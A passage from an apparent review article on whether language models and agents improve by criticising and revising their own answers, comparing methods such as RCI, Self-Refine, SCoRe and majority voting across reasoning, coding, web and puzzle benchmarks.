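The agent without plan criticism still has solved examples in its prompt, writes a plan and goes through at least one implicit round, so it is not a zero-shot baseline. The comparison therefore tests whether plan criticism adds anything to an agent that already has this help, a comparison missing from the original paper. Its main weakness is that most of the tasks are easy for the agents of the time and need only a short plan. Checkboxes, the one task that improved, can require many clicks, so criticism may be more useful for longer plans, but this is a guess from a single task.

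The absolute scores also differ. Kim and colleagues reported 100% on all six tasks with gpt-3.5-turbo, while Furuta and colleagues got 84.5% at the recommended setting. One possible reason is that the model changed between the two studies, which may also have changed the value of plan criticism. Kim and colleagues used the model between January and March 2023, and Furuta and colleagues did most of their work between July and September.

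### Longer tasks

If criticism mainly helps with long plans, gains should be easier to find on longer tasks. Furuta and colleagues built CompWoB, a benchmark of 50 tasks that each combine two to eight MiniWoB++ tasks. One might require the agent to tick some boxes, enter a password and then close a dialog box. The agent receives a reward only if it completes every part. Its prompt can include solved examples of the separate tasks but none of the combination.

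With gpt-3.5-turbo, RCI's success rate fell from 90.6% on the original tasks to 28.7% on the combined ones. With GPT-4, it reached 56.0% on the combined tasks. Independent errors alone would not explain the fall to 28.7%, because an agent that succeeded on each part 90.6% of the time would complete two parts in a row 82% of the time and eight in a row 45%. The 90.6% is the original result, so changes in the model may explain some of the fall, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main cause.

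The agents often left out necessary steps. In one failed attempt, the instruction asked for two buttons and then some checkboxes, but the RCI agent's steps began with the second button. A critic could have caught this by comparing the plan with the instruction, without seeing the page. RCI's success also fell, to 19.2% with gpt-3.5-turbo and 43.5% with GPT-4, when Furuta and colleagues reworded instructions to mention the first action last, as in "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button".

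GPT-4 succeeded on 71.5% of attempts at combinations of two easy tasks but only 11.6% of attempts at tasks that moved from one page to another, such as from a login form to an inbox. An agent that plans and criticises before acting does both before it sees the second page. State grounding can adapt each command once that page appears, but by then the agent has finished criticising its plan.

RCI still did better with gpt-3.5-turbo than the two other prompting methods, which scored about 25% and 21%. Furuta and colleagues suggest that repeated self-criticism may work better on unfamiliar tasks. That is possible, but the methods also differ in their examples, how they handle the page and the form of their plans. All the RCI runs used one round of plan criticism, the setting that had done worst in the six-task test, so it isn't known how the agent would have done on the combined tasks without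 that criticism. A much smaller model that Furuta and colleagues had trained on the separate tasks reached 61.5%.

### Planning in one pass and reflecting after failure

*A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* describes an agent that plans more simply and receives no solved examples. The agent lists every action it can take on the current screen towards the goal, then carries them out in order without reconsidering them. It plans again when it reaches a new screen.

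On ten tasks that need only one action, the agent succeeded 96.4% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 99.8% for RCI. Nearly all of the gap comes from one ambiguous task, and the agent completed the other nine every time. The table shows the results for tasks with several actions.

| Type of task | RCI | One-pass agent, first attempt | One-pass agent, after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several actions on one screen, 16 tasks | 96.1% | 95.3% | 97.3%, up to three attempts |
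| Several actions across screens, 11 tasks | 85.8% | 73.5% | 87.3%, up to five attempts |

On single-screen tasks, an agent with no examples and no criticism came within a point of RCI. With 25 attempts per task, that difference could easily be due to chance. On tasks that spanned several screens, RCI did much better than the one-pass agent's first attempts.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of criticism, however. The one-pass agent used Google's PaLM 2, while RCI used GPT-3.5, had solved examples and could see more of the page. The paper reports that in five of the 13 tasks it examined that should have spanned several screens, the HTML revealed content that a user would see only after clicking. The one-pass agent had to click to see that content. This may account for part of RCI's lead on tasks with several screens, because planning is much easier when an agent already knows what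 is behind a tab.

The retries depend on signals from the environment. After each attempt, a program classifies how it ended:

- correct: the agent completed the task;
- failed: the agent did not do what the task required;
- incomplete: the attempt ended before the task was done;
- exception: the system could not carry out an action;
- no change: an action left the screen as it was;
- cycle: the agent returned to an earlier screen.

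The program detects the last two by comparing the HTML with that of earlier screens. Each kind of failure has its own prompt, which asks the model to find its earliest mistake and suggest a different action. The agent then replays its steps up to that mistake and takes the suggested action instead.

The process ends at the first correct attempt, so later attempts cannot undo a success, just as under label stopping. The rise from 73.5% to 87.3% means that further attempts repaired about half of the failures, once the agent had a signal that they were failures.

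Some of these repairs may need very little criticism. The agent keeps a list of clicks that have failed and disables them on the next attempt, so on a page with a few tabs it could find the right one by trying each in turn. The designers added these controls because, in early tests, the model repeated mistakes, failed to follow its own corrected plan or alternated between two wrong actions. Both the disabled clicks and the rules for managing past reflections improved results on five hard tasks.

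*Reflexion* (2023) relies on similar signals, with its agent writing notes for the next attempt in response to a score or a verdict of success or failure. The paper reports a gain of 22 percentage points over strong baselines after 12 rounds of learning on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Kim and colleagues present their RCI agent as easier to extend to new tasks because it doesn't need such a success signal. That is an advantage of RCI, but the difference also means that Reflexion's gains are not evidence that criticising a plan before the first action helps.

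### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies of web, computer-use or coding agents isolate the effect of revision without a reward, a test or the result of an action. Most agents now check an action after carrying it out, or learn to correct themselves through extra training. In *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025), a separate agent compares the screens before and after each action and explains any failure, such as an error message about invalid login details. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) trains models to recognise and undo wrong actions. *VisCritic* (2026) can score several possible actions in advance if another model predicts the resulting screens, but its recommended default is to check real screenshots after the action.

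*Agent-Reflex* (2026) gives a reason for preferring evidence from the environment. The model that wrote a failed plan also writes the criticism, so the criticism can be only as good as that model's understanding of the environment. If a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal, nothing in the prompt contradicts the plan, and the criticism tends to repeat the plan. The argument is even stronger before the first action, when there is no result to compare with the plan.

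Some recent agents use a critic to judge actions in advance. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses one critic before each action and another after it. In a sample of 200 steps, the critic used before each action agreed with human experts 88.7% of the time, and the one used after it agreed about 90% of the time. The small difference suggests that a critic can often judge whether an action is sensible without seeing its result. But if most sampled actions were sound, a critic that approved all of them would also agree with the experts most of the time.

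*DeReAct* (2026) measures how the final success rate changes when a critic can reject an action before the agent takes it. For the Qwen3 model, the critic added 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, but only 0.7 on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The critic judges each action using a compact record of what the agent has already established, so results from earlier actions inform its decisions. For Qwen3, adding this record raised the share of rejected actions from 4.3% to 28.1% on GAIA but lowered it from 32.6% to 16.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

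Stronger models seem to gain less from this critic. It rejected only about 2% of the actions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. When it judged Opus's actions on GAIA from the raw history instead of the compact record, success fell by 2.2 points. Opus did no better on GAIA with the full system than with a version without the critic.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) reports a clearer gain from criticising plans. Its agents plan activities in a simulated physical environment, and a critic reviews each plan before they begin. Plans written without criticism contained inefficiencies and subtle conflicts between the agent's values. Plan scores rose with further rounds of criticism and were highest with four rounds. The score measures how well a plan serves the agent's values, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the agent completes more tasks. Improving a workable plan may also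 be easier than deciding whether a particular click is right.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports the closest recent test for coding agents. Claude's first patches solved 33 of 44 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The count was 32 after an ordinary second review, which started from the same patches and messages, and 33 after a review guided by a set of verification procedures. The ordinary review took almost ten minutes per task on average.

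The same paper also applied a guided review to the full set of 500 tasks. The review repaired eight failing patches and broke two working ones. Another 405 patches passed both before and after the review, including 86 that it had changed. If the results cover all 500 tasks, the wrong-to-right rate was about 9% and the right-to-wrong rate about 0.5%. The ratio of these rates is well above the roughly 4.4 needed to break even at the starting success rate. However, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about one time in nine, and the experiment did not compare the guided review with an ordinary one. The review was also not entirely free of feedback, because some reports describe running code, though most of those examined relied on reading the source or reasoning by hand.

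Limiting how often a critic can interrupt may matter as much as the quality of its comments. In *Opera* (2026), a critic comments on a coding agent's work during long tasks, and filters decide which comments reach the agent. When a model criticised its own work, the filters let through only a third of its comments. The model kept raising new issues instead of following up on the one that was still open. *Opera* suggests that this filtering partly explains why self-criticism remained useful. The agents also run commands as they work, so the benefit does not come from criticism alone.

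Tests can provide stronger evidence, but only if they are good. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests without seeing the proposed patch, and another revises the patch based on the results while the tests stay fixed. This separation is meant to prevent the patch and the tests from sharing a misunderstanding of the bug. Model-written tests could help or harm the repair, depending on their quality. With both agents specially trained, the system solved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 percentage points more than the original agent without tests.

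A further experiment suggests that a critic may add little when it has to choose between revisions before running them. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Anything*, had a coding model propose four revisions of a program and select one to run. The final success rate was 26.0% with random selection and 26.3% with a fixed verifier. A model trained to predict what would happen when the program ran raised the rate to 29.2%, and updating that model with real test results raised it to 31.2%. All four versions received test results between rounds, so the experiment compares ways of choosing a revision and does not measure performance without feedback.

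MiniWoB++ has also become less useful for measuring such gains. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) found that its agent could already solve many task types without help, so it used four harder ones. The agent solved 42 of 100 tasks on its first attempt. A loop that reflected on failures, trained the model on the lessons and tried again solved 54. The original agent solved 55 when given three independent attempts, so simply retrying worked as well as the loop.

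Cui and colleagues also report a much larger gain on one MiniWoB++ task, where the agent has to tick the right checkboxes and submit them. Success rose from 51% to 99%, and repeated clicks fell from 237 to none. A control system reached 98% on the same task. Like RCI, the method has "recursive" and "improvement" in its name, but its gains come from using feedback from the agent's interactions to update both the agent and a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

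An agent can also gather evidence before it acts, rather than rely on its own opinion of the plan. The agent in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) first examines the files and applications a task mentions, without changing them, to check whether the task is possible. It may give up at this stage only if it finds evidence that the task cannot be done.

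## What the loop is compared with: instructions, computing cost and models that already check themselves

Most experiments so far compare a revised answer with the same model's first answer. This comparison can make revision look better than it is. The first prompt may leave out part of the task, the loop uses more computation than a single answer, and some newer models already review their work before answering.

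### Instructions that arrive only with the criticism

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model comment on its own output and rewrite it up to four times. Their prompts contain more guidance than RCI's. Each step includes worked examples for the task, and the feedback examples point to a specific fault and suggest a change, such as replacing a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N with the formula N(N + 1)/2. The revision prompt also includes all the earlier drafts and comments. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the feedback contains a stop signal, so the correct answer isn't needed to decide when to stop.

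The table gives the scores for two of the models, in percent.

| Task | ChatGPT, first output | ChatGPT, revised | GPT-4, first output | GPT-4, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 40.1 | 59.9 | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 11.4 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Making code more readable | 27.7 | 63.1 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 27.2 | 37.2 | 30.4 | 56.0 |
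| Writing a sentence with given words | 44.0 | 67.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 23.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving GSM8K problems | 74.8 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Some of these gains look larger than they are. In the dialogue task, each model's two scores add up to 100% because they are shares of a head-to-head vote. GPT-4's 49-point gain means the revised reply won about three times out of four, whereas a revision that made no difference would win half the time.

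The loop made almost no difference on mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. About 25% of its first answers were wrong, so even if the other 6% of its feedback all pointed to real errors, it missed at least three-quarters of the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues report gains of more than five points when an outside source could tell the model its answer was wrong.

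The sentence-writing task shows how an incomplete first prompt can produce a gain. The model has to use all of the 20 to 30 words it receives, and the score measures how many it covers. The original first prompt did not clearly state that every word had to appear, but the feedback prompt asked the model to identify the missing words. The model therefore received the full requirement only after writing its first draft.

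Huang and colleagues reran this task with GPT-3.5. They then added an instruction to the first prompt, "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts", and left the revision prompts unchanged.

| First prompt | Coverage after one call | Coverage after revision, seven calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
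| With the full requirement | 81.8% | 75.1% |

A single call with the complete instruction did much better than seven calls with the incomplete one. Revising the draft from the single call then lowered its coverage. For a list of 25 words, coverage would fall from about 20 words to about 19.

The rerun has two weaknesses. Its instruction asks for a paragraph, while Madaan and colleagues describe the task as writing a sentence, so some of the improvement may come from allowing longer text. Coverage also doesn't measure readability, which revision might have improved. Even so, the original gain in coverage isn't good evidence for revision, because the revised text started from the same incomplete first prompt.

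Huang and colleagues explain the result by treating the criticism as an extra prompt. If the first prompt is well designed, the first response should already be close to the best the model can give. More text helps if it adds something about the task. Otherwise, it may lead the model away from a good answer.

Madaan and colleagues tested whether their gains came just from producing more outputs. They had ChatGPT write four outputs without feedback, and human judges still preferred the revised output to all four. This comparison controls for the number of attempts but not for the instructions, because if a prompt leaves out a requirement, four outputs written from it may all have the same fault.

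Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere. In some tasks, the worked examples in Self-Refine's first prompts had wrong labels, while the revision prompts had suitable instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, the first prompt did not ask for a harmless response, so harmful content was an easy fault to fix in revision. This matters less for Bai and colleagues, who wanted the revised responses as training data.

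RCI's reasoning tests largely avoid this problem. Asking the model to find problems with an answer adds no information about what a correct answer should contain, so a fuller task description is unlikely to explain any gain. The problem is more likely to affect the computer agent's state grounding, because only the revision prompt mentions the page.

### The cost of extra calls

One round of explicit RCI takes three calls to the model, including the call for the first answer. Two rounds take five, and k rounds take 2k + 1. The later calls also have longer prompts. With five calls, someone could instead ask the same question five times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

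Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model each answer a question and then revise their answers with the others' as input. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 for the debate and tested both methods on the whole GSM8K test set.

| Answers generated | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (no vote) | |
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2%, after one round |
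| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0%, after two rounds |

Debate gained more than six points over a single answer, but voting over nine separate answers gained almost twice as much, so debate's gain alone doesn't show that mutual criticism works. The original paper on debate had compared it with a vote over only three answers, which debate narrowly beats. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as another way of combining several answers, in which the models, rather than a vote count, combine them.

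The RCI and voting tests used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the starting scores were close enough for a rough comparison. With three calls, RCI lowered the score by 0.8 points, while voting raised it by 5.8. Voting over six answers scored 85.3% without using any labels, slightly higher than the 84.3% for RCI with label stopping. However, RCI with label stopping needed fewer calls, averaging less than two per question.

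Voting can improve accuracy without a critic because a model's mistakes vary more than its correct answers do. Suppose a model gives the correct $45,000 for Valerie's family 60% of the time and $30,000 the other 40%. The most common of three answers is right 65% of the time, and the most common of nine 73%. In arithmetic, wrong answers are often spread over many different numbers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes.

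Voting lowers accuracy when the model usually makes the same mistake. If $45,000 came up only 40% of the time, a vote over nine answers would be right 27% of the time. As the number of votes grows, the score on a test approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. Voting helps if that share is higher than the average accuracy of a single answer.

Voting over several answers doesn't always improve accuracy. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a vote over three answers lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about sentences, and by 2.5 points on GPQA, while using roughly three times as much computation. *Batch-of-Thought* attributes the drops to noise from having so few votes. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, so it can't serve as a simple baseline for most of the writing tasks in *Self-Refine*.

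### Criteria for a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues set different requirements for each of their three questions about self-correction.

| Question | First answers | What to compare the final answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model correct itself using only its own abilities? | The best the model can produce, from the same information as the revision | The first answers |
| Can it correct itself with external information? | The best it can produce, using that information where possible | The first answers |
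| Are the final answers better than those of other methods? | Any | Strong baselines at a comparable computing cost |

The "best possible" first answer makes full use of everything the revision step can use. A test that lets a model search the web only when revising fails this requirement, because the model could have searched before answering. Running code is different, because a model has no program to run until it has written one.

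Kim and colleagues' reasoning tests address the first question, and their computer tests address the third. A loop can succeed on one question and fail on another. For instance, a revision that adds two points to the best possible first answer is a real correction, but it may be poor value if voting adds six points for the same money.

Kamoi and colleagues also ask researchers to use strong criticism prompts before reporting that self-correction fails, because a badly worded prompt may otherwise explain the failure. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend putting equal effort into the initial prompt and the criticism prompt.

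### Equal-budget tests in 2025 and 2026

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared methods by the number of tokens they generate, which are the small pieces of text that models produce one at a time. This is more precise than counting calls to the model, because a criticism may be much shorter than a solution. Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question, calculated how accuracy and token use rise with the number of votes, and used the results to find how accurate voting is when it uses exactly as many tokens as each rival method. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each test had 150 questions. Self-Refine ran for three rounds without access to correct answers.

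| Model size and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at the same token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine generated about five or six times as many tokens as a single answer but scored exactly the same in five of the six cases. The models probably repeated most of their first answers, since corrections and new errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly in five cases. Self-Refine scored below voting in every case, and three of the differences remained significant after a correction for testing several methods.

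To test judgement separately, Mirzaei had each model write eight answers to a question and choose the best, then compared its choice with the most common of the eight. The most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, the gap was two points or less and could easily be due to chance. The smallest model chose the first answer on its list about three-quarters of the time, so its choices depended heavily on an answer's position.

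These models are small by current standards, and Mirzaei did only one run of each method that involves random sampling. The compute figures also exclude input text, and this omission favours Self-Refine because its prompts keep growing.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion with five larger open models. Each model either answered a question and was then told two, five or eight times to review its reasoning for gaps or errors, or wrote three, six or nine separate answers. Both methods combined the answers by voting and allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each step or separate answer. Successive review scored higher in 43 of the 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive steps and 30.0% with six separate answers.

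The token limit probably explains much of this. A separate answer that hits the limit is lost, but a model in the review condition can continue its unfinished reasoning in the next step. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-OSS-20B, one of the five models, wrote about 5,800 tokens on average before it reached any answer to an AIME problem. If it wrote as much here, many first attempts would have been cut off, and the "review" would have continued them. The lead was also much smaller on GPQA, at under five points in 11 of 15 comparisons.

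Some of the published scores conflict. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024, the main results give 66.7% for six successive steps, but the comparison of voting methods gives at most 56.7% for the same set-up. The experiment is reasonable evidence that long problems need long attempts, but weaker evidence that criticism beats voting.

A loop may do better if it revises selectively. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to guide refinement and decide when to stop. On most benchmarks, it matched or beat a vote over 20 answers with between a half and a twelfth of the tokens. In one test on AIME 2024, it scored 90.0% against 90.6% for the vote, with about a fifth of the computation. However, gains from voting tend to level off, so a vote over fewer answers might have scored almost as well as the 20-answer vote with much less computation.

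*Think More or Read More?* (2026) finds that extra rounds of refinement help mainly models of middling ability, which still make errors but can fix some of them. Even for these models, the gains are small for the number of tokens they use. It also finds that voting does at least as well as debate, but the difference can be slight. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the difference was under one point once the models could use 6,000 tokens and each method used its best number of copies. The five-point gap that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be larger than usual.

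### Training a model to revise

Training can also change the baseline by improving the model's first answer. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents SCoRe, a method that trains a model to attempt each problem twice. Reinforcement learning rewards successful outputs and makes similar ones more likely. SCoRe calculates these rewards from the correct answers during training, but the model doesn't have those answers when it is tested, so its revisions are intrinsic.

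Simply rewarding correct second attempts didn't teach the model to revise. A model can earn the reward by improving a poor first attempt, or by making the best first attempt it can and then leaving it alone. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary training led to the second strategy. SCoRe discourages it in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can then earn more only by revising better.
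2. The model earns rewards for both attempts, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) on the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus.

The bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer, negative when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero otherwise. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH.

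| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Supervised training on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

Training with SCoRe improved revision mostly by making the model less likely to change correct answers to wrong ones. The rate of such changes fell from 30% in the untrained model to 2.3%, while the rate of changes from wrong to correct rose from 9.7% to 14.5%.

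The size of SCoRe's gain depends on the baseline. Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe raised accuracy on the second attempt by 23 points, from 41.4% to 64.4%. But the untrained model's second attempts were 11 points less accurate than its first, so nobody would ask it for one. SCoRe's second attempts were 11.8 points more accurate than the untrained model's first attempts, and 7.4 of those points came from better first attempts. They were only 2.6 points better than the model trained only on single attempts, or 13 problems out of 500, and took an extra call. A difference of that size could be due to chance.

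The evidence from programming is stronger. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, without seeing the test cases. Even without this training, the model gained a few points from revision. The trained model's first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's, so better first answers cannot explain the gain.

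Revision by a SCoRe-trained model also did better than voting alone. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting over 32 separate answers raised accuracy on MATH by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers that the model had each revised once raised it by 10.5. In Mirzaei's tests, models without such training did worse when they used tokens for revision than when they used them for more answers.

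### Models that check their work before answering

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 may check an initial answer, try another method and revise the answer before giving a final one. This can happen in response to one ordinary prompt, so zero-shot prompting of these models already includes a form of self-review, and an RCI loop adds a second review.

Kang and colleagues studied how much the built-in review contributes by comparing the first answer a model reached with the one it finally gave. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight open reasoning models. Another model marked each place in the reasoning where an answer appeared, and human reviewers accepted about 94% of the marks in a sample.

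More than 90% of the reflections between answers confirmed the previous answer, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Most of the answers were correct, and a reflection on a correct answer should confirm it, so these figures don't show that reflection is nearly useless. Its effect on the wrong answers is more informative. The table gives average scores over five sets of problems, and the last column is the rise in score divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

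| Model | First answer reached | Final answer | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

Reflection therefore changes few answers but helps more than it hurts on average. Kang and colleagues also tested this by stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached an answer. Its average score fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the score of its first answers in the table, and it generated 30% fewer tokens.

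The models typically went over their answers more often on MATH-500, the easiest set, than on the AIME problems, where they made more errors. Magistral-Small, for example, stated an answer about nine times per problem on MATH-500 and about four times on AIME.

Training seems to improve the first answer much more than the review. When Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, better first answers added 4.6 and 7.7 points, while later reflections added only 0.3 and 0.1. They found the same pattern when they trained two smaller models on worked solutions. Models trained on solutions with six successive answers scored about four points higher than models trained on solutions that stopped at the first, but nearly all of the gain was in the models' own first answers.

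Kang and colleagues then varied the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction, from none to all. Changing the share made no clear difference to the models' accuracy or their ability to fix a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that long solutions help by showing several ways to solve the same problem. SCoRe's results are compatible with this, because its second stage explicitly rewarded the model for improving an answer, which training on example corrections does not do.

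An added request for criticism has less room to improve these models' answers, because the remaining errors are ones that their own checking didn't fix. DeepSeek-R1-0528 gets 90.6% of its answers right. If another review made it change 7.9% of those correct answers to wrong ones, the rate at which "Are you sure?" did so for an earlier version on BoolQ, it would have to correct about three-quarters of its remaining errors to break even.

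Sharma and Chopra's experiment tested two reasoning models on GPQA. Going from two requests for review to eight raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 66.2% to 76.3% but left GPT-OSS-20B's at about 61%. GPT-OSS-120B also gained six points when it wrote nine separate answers instead of three, so more computing may explain much of its improvement. The 4,096-token limit makes the rest of the gain hard to interpret.

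## Tasks where a second pass helps without feedback

Most of the losses described so far came on questions that a model can check only by solving them again. On tasks that are easier to check, a second pass can bring large gains without any feedback. The broadest recent evidence comes from Stav and colleagues, who had five models answer logic puzzles, reasoning questions and word games at temperature 0 and then revise their own answers.

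### Logic puzzles and reasoning questions

The largest gains came on the SAT puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x1 is true or x15 is false", that must all be true. One has 19 variables and 40 clauses. There are 524,288 ways to assign true or false to its variables, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the clauses.

The table gives the score before and after revision. Codenames is a word game with its own points, and the other scores are percentages.

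| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 1.178 → 1.215 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 0.990 → 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 0.950 → 1.030 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 1.198 → 1.289 |
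| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 1.890 → 2.068 |

All five models scored higher on the SAT after a second pass. Claude Haiku corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers and changed none of its 177 correct ones to wrong ones. Mistral Large, the weakest of the five, changed only five of its 81 correct answers to wrong ones. On BBEH multiple choice, it did this to 39 of 111 correct answers, and its score fell slightly, as did Claude Haiku's. Across all the tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, Wordle and Hangman, scores rose in 31 of 35 comparisons, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant.

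The prompts may explain part of this gain. The first SAT prompt asks for an assignment that satisfies all the clauses, while the revision prompt tells the model to check the clauses one by one. With that instruction in the first prompt, the model might have caught some of its errors without a second call.

On BBEH the two prompts differ more. The first calls the model a "precise short-answer engine" or a multiple-choice one and doesn't invite it to reason, while the revision prompt says it may "think step by step". Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning for the first time rather than from finding fault with the earlier answer. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-3.5 reviewed answers it had given without reasoning. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the first prompt does ask for step-by-step reasoning, and all five models still improved, two of them significantly. Four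 of the five ended below 25% on that test, so they may have gained just by abandoning attractive wrong options.

### How easily an answer can be checked

Stav and colleagues looked for a pattern in the gains across BBEH's 23 kinds of task. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each kind from 1 to 100 on how easily someone could verify a proposed answer and on how much reasoning the task needs, then compared the ratings with the average gain across the five models. Some of the results are below.

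| Kind of task | Ease of checking | Reasoning needed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Word sorting | 74 | 46 | +7.9 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

The gains had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning, where 1 means two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains had almost no correlation with starting accuracy (0.05), so low first scores don't explain the pattern.

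The pattern is loose, however. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out an arrangement of people from a set of clues, gained the most despite a low rating for ease of checking. For individual models, the correlation between gain and ease of checking ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku. The pattern is clearest among the four kinds of task that lost accuracy, three of which had low ratings on both scales.

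The prompts could also explain why the gain is linked to reasoning. A prompt that asks for a short answer should do the most harm on tasks that need long reasoning, so a revision prompt that allows reasoning should help most on those tasks. The link with ease of checking is harder to explain this way. Both ratings come from models, and Stav and colleagues treat the analysis as indicative because those models may be biased.

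The experiment has two other limits. The SAT loop is simpler, with no separate written criticism, which may partly explain its low number of spoiled answers. The revised answers also took two or three calls, and the experiment didn't compare revision with other ways of using those calls. Voting over several answers would be easy on multiple-choice questions but awkward on SAT, where many assignments can be right.

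### Word games

In this version of Codenames, one copy of the model sees six words and gives a one-word clue that should point to three of them and away from the other three. Another copy guesses, gaining a point for each right word and losing one for each wrong word. Only the clue is revised. Claude Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell by a tenth of a point per game, so it seems to have rewritten good clues along with bad ones.

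Stav and colleagues suggest treating a very high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs adjusting. This sign is imperfect, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved significantly. A clue has no single correct form, and a model that rewrites nearly everything can still improve if its second attempts are better on average.

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and the score falls from 1 to 0 as the player takes longer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 45% of its guesses, and its score rose from 0.088 to 0.275. Mistral Large's score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though it didn't change any guesses, so the drop must come from variation between runs, which can occur even at temperature 0.

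The revision prompts for Wordle and Hangman attribute the guess to "another player", whereas the RCI prompts refer to "your previous answer". This difference may matter because Tsui found that models correct an error more readily when it appears in someone else's text.

### GPT-4 as a critic of its own plans

Planning problems are also easy to check, at least for a program, but the evidence on them conflicts. In Blocksworld, the model must turn one arrangement of blocks into another by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. Each action has conditions. For example, the model can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Checking a plan means following it action by action, confirming that each action's conditions hold, and comparing the final arrangement with the goal.

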